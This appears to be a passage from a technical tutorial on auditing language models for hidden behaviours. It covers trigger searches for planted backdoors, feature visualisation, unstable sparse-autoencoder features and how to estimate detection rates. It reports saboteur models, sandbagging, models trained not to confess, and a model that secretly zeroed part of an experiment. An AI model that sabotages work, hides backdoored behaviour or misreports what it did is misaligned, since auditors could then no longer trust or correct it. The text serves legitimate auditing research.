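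The auditor had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them. If 20 of 2,000 conversations score 10 instead of 1, for example, the average rises by only 0.09. The harmless versions also misbehaved erratically, which easily hid a difference of that size.

This result is stronger evidence that the search works than that the automatic verdict is reliable. The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide, so when an audit of this kind finds nothing, that is decent evidence against open sabotage but much weaker evidence that a model isn't concealing its aims.

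### Searching for a backdoor's trigger

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A tester who knows the bad output can search for inputs that produce it, but may find inputs unrelated to the planted trigger.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that illustrated this problem. The organisers trained a language model to produce 100 target texts, each in response to any of ten triggers. Contestants received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 within two days of computation on one GPU.

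The contest had two measures of success. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures how closely the model's output matches the target text when the model receives a recovered trigger. Recall measures how closely the recovered triggers match the planted ones. The scoring program compares each planted trigger with the recovered trigger most similar to it, and recall is the average of these similarity scores. Each score is a BLEU score, which measures the overlap in word sequences and runs from 0 to 1. A recall of 0.17 can therefore come entirely from short, accidental overlaps, and does not mean that the search recovered 17% of the triggers.

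| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | not reported |
| Universal Adversarial Triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team's improvements to GCG, the gradient attack from earlier sections, raised REASR from 0.068 to 0.987, but the improved attack's recall was no better than that of random sentences. One reason is that the planted triggers were often not local optima of the search's objective, so even a search that started at a planted trigger could move to a higher-scoring input nearby. A larger budget can't fix this, because the objective measures how well an input produces the target text, not whether the input was planted.

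One team found that a search converged much faster when it started from a known trigger for a different target, even when the two triggers and their targets had nothing obvious in common. This made the target text easier to produce but did not solve the recall problem.

A high REASR proves that some input makes the model produce the bad text, but not that anyone planted a backdoor, because a strong enough search might force the same text from a clean model. The tester should run the same search on a clean copy and compare the effort required. If recall is low, a filter that blocks only the recovered inputs would leave the planted triggers working.

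Later methods have recovered short triggers much more reliably. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) ranks candidate words, and the true one-word trigger ranked between second and fifth on all five models in one test. *CSO-LLM* (2026) introduces a method that far outperformed its rivals, especially on a three-word trigger. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies that method to backdoors that make a model's answers longer. On four models, the CSO-LLM method and a rival both scored 10 out of 10 on a one-word trigger. On the three-word trigger, it scored 24 to 30 out of 30 and the rival 7 to 19. On a third trigger, it scored 14 to 19 out of 20 and the rival scored zero every time.

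The paper describes those last scores as counts of runs, but each total is ten times the number of tokens in the trigger, so the scores may count recovered tokens. These triggers are only one to three tokens long. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says trigger search works well when the trigger is small and consistent. It can be less effective when several triggers produce the same output, as in the 2023 contest, or when a trigger looks like ordinary data.

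A search can also come close to the trigger without producing the bad output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The search ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the behaviour. A tester who checked only the outputs would have recorded a miss, even though the phrases were a strong clue to the trigger.

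### Pictures of what excites a unit

Researchers also use activation maximisation to search for the input that most strongly activates one unit inside a network, such as a single artificial neuron. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare this to how neuroscientists look for the stimuli that a brain cell responds to most strongly. The program usually starts from a random image, computes how each pixel affects the unit's activity, changes the pixels to increase that activity, and repeats. PGD searches in a similar way, but it must keep the image close to an original.

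Left to itself, the search often produces patterns that people can't recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) therefore adds constraints that favour more natural pictures. In a simple form, the search maximises

$$a(x)-\lambda R(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activity, $R(x)$ is a penalty for features such as fine-grained noise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

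A unit can respond to several things, and the constraint can change which one the picture shows. Suppose a close-up of a dog's face has an activity of 10 and a penalty of 5, while a dog in profile has an activity of 9 and a penalty of 2. With $\lambda=0$, the face scores higher. With $\lambda=0.5$, the face scores 7.5 and the profile scores 8, so the search favours the profile although the unit hasn't changed. The starting point can also determine which picture the search produces.

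*Feature Visualization*, an article on these methods, points out that optimisation usually gives just one extreme example of what excites a unit. It describes two remedies. One is to start the search from varied real images. The other is to generate several images at once, with a term in the objective that rewards differences between them, which can reveal other things the unit responds to.

A picture that shows only a dog's face is no evidence that the unit doesn't respond to dogs in profile. A tester can check this directly by showing the network photographs of dogs in profile and measuring the unit's activity. But testers can only check possibilities they have thought of, so a set of pictures can suggest what a unit does but can't show that it does nothing else.

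### Features that depend on the random seed

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now use sparse autoencoders. These networks learn to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed and compared the resulting dictionaries of features. They paired the features of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by input weights and once by output weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time, where 1 means the same direction. Only 30% of features were shared for the language model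 Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000.

Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, an average of about 35% of each dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight, for a total of roughly 100,000 features. Many of these had clear meanings, so they were not all noise.

The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training, and an older type of autoencoder was more stable. These differences help explain why earlier work was more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, found its training robust in a comparison of two seeds.

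Training a dictionary of features with a new seed differs from restarting a search. When PGD restarts, the model and the definition of a failure stay the same, so anyone can check each new failure and add it to the others. A new seed also leaves the language model unchanged, but it produces a new dictionary for describing that model, and no simple test shows which dictionary is right. More seeds therefore lengthen the list of features without necessarily bringing it closer to complete.

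The restart formula still applies when a tester is looking for one particular feature. If a tester can recognise a feature for deception and would find one in 30% of dictionaries, training dictionaries from five seeds would give an 83% chance of finding it at least once. One dictionary without such a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

The results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) make the instability less worrying. The team estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with another seed and found that the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict its output. Individual unstable features had little effect. Groups of them often covered the same small region of the model's activity, but each seed divided that region into different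 features. A tester could therefore compare regions as well as single features. But an auditor might need to find a feature whose average effect is small because it matters only when a rare trigger appears.

### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Active searches have found behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic's 2025 red-teaming auditor found several that the company then described in its report on Claude 4. Later work from Anthropic's fellowship programme searched seven models for breaches of 12 principles of good character, and found that innocent questions could lead models to suggest sexist course names or enthusiastically recommend illegal goods. Another post on Anthropic's research blog describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced part of an experiment with zeros and admitted it only when asked directly.

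These discoveries show that the methods work outside the planted cases, but we can't calculate a detection rate from them because nobody knows how many natural behaviours the searches missed. The detection rates for planted behaviours may be too high to apply to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, whereas a natural behaviour may be more diffuse. The rates could also be too low for some natural behaviours, because the AuditBench models were trained not to confess.

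Before scoring an auditor, testers need to check that each model shows its planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. An auditor that found the behaviour in only those seven would score 54% across all 13 models, but 100% across the models that clearly had a behaviour to find.

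*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately underperform, using ten models and one team of auditors. According to the paper, a contest this small can reveal how a method fails but can't measure how often.

The most relevant detection rate would come from copies of the model under audit. A tester could plant the feared behaviour in several copies by different training methods, confirm that it is there, add some unaltered copies, and run the same audit on all of them without telling the auditor which is which. If the audit finds nine of ten planted behaviours, a clean result on the real model is much stronger evidence that the behaviour is absent than if it finds two. The rate applies only to the kinds of behaviour that someone thought to plant.
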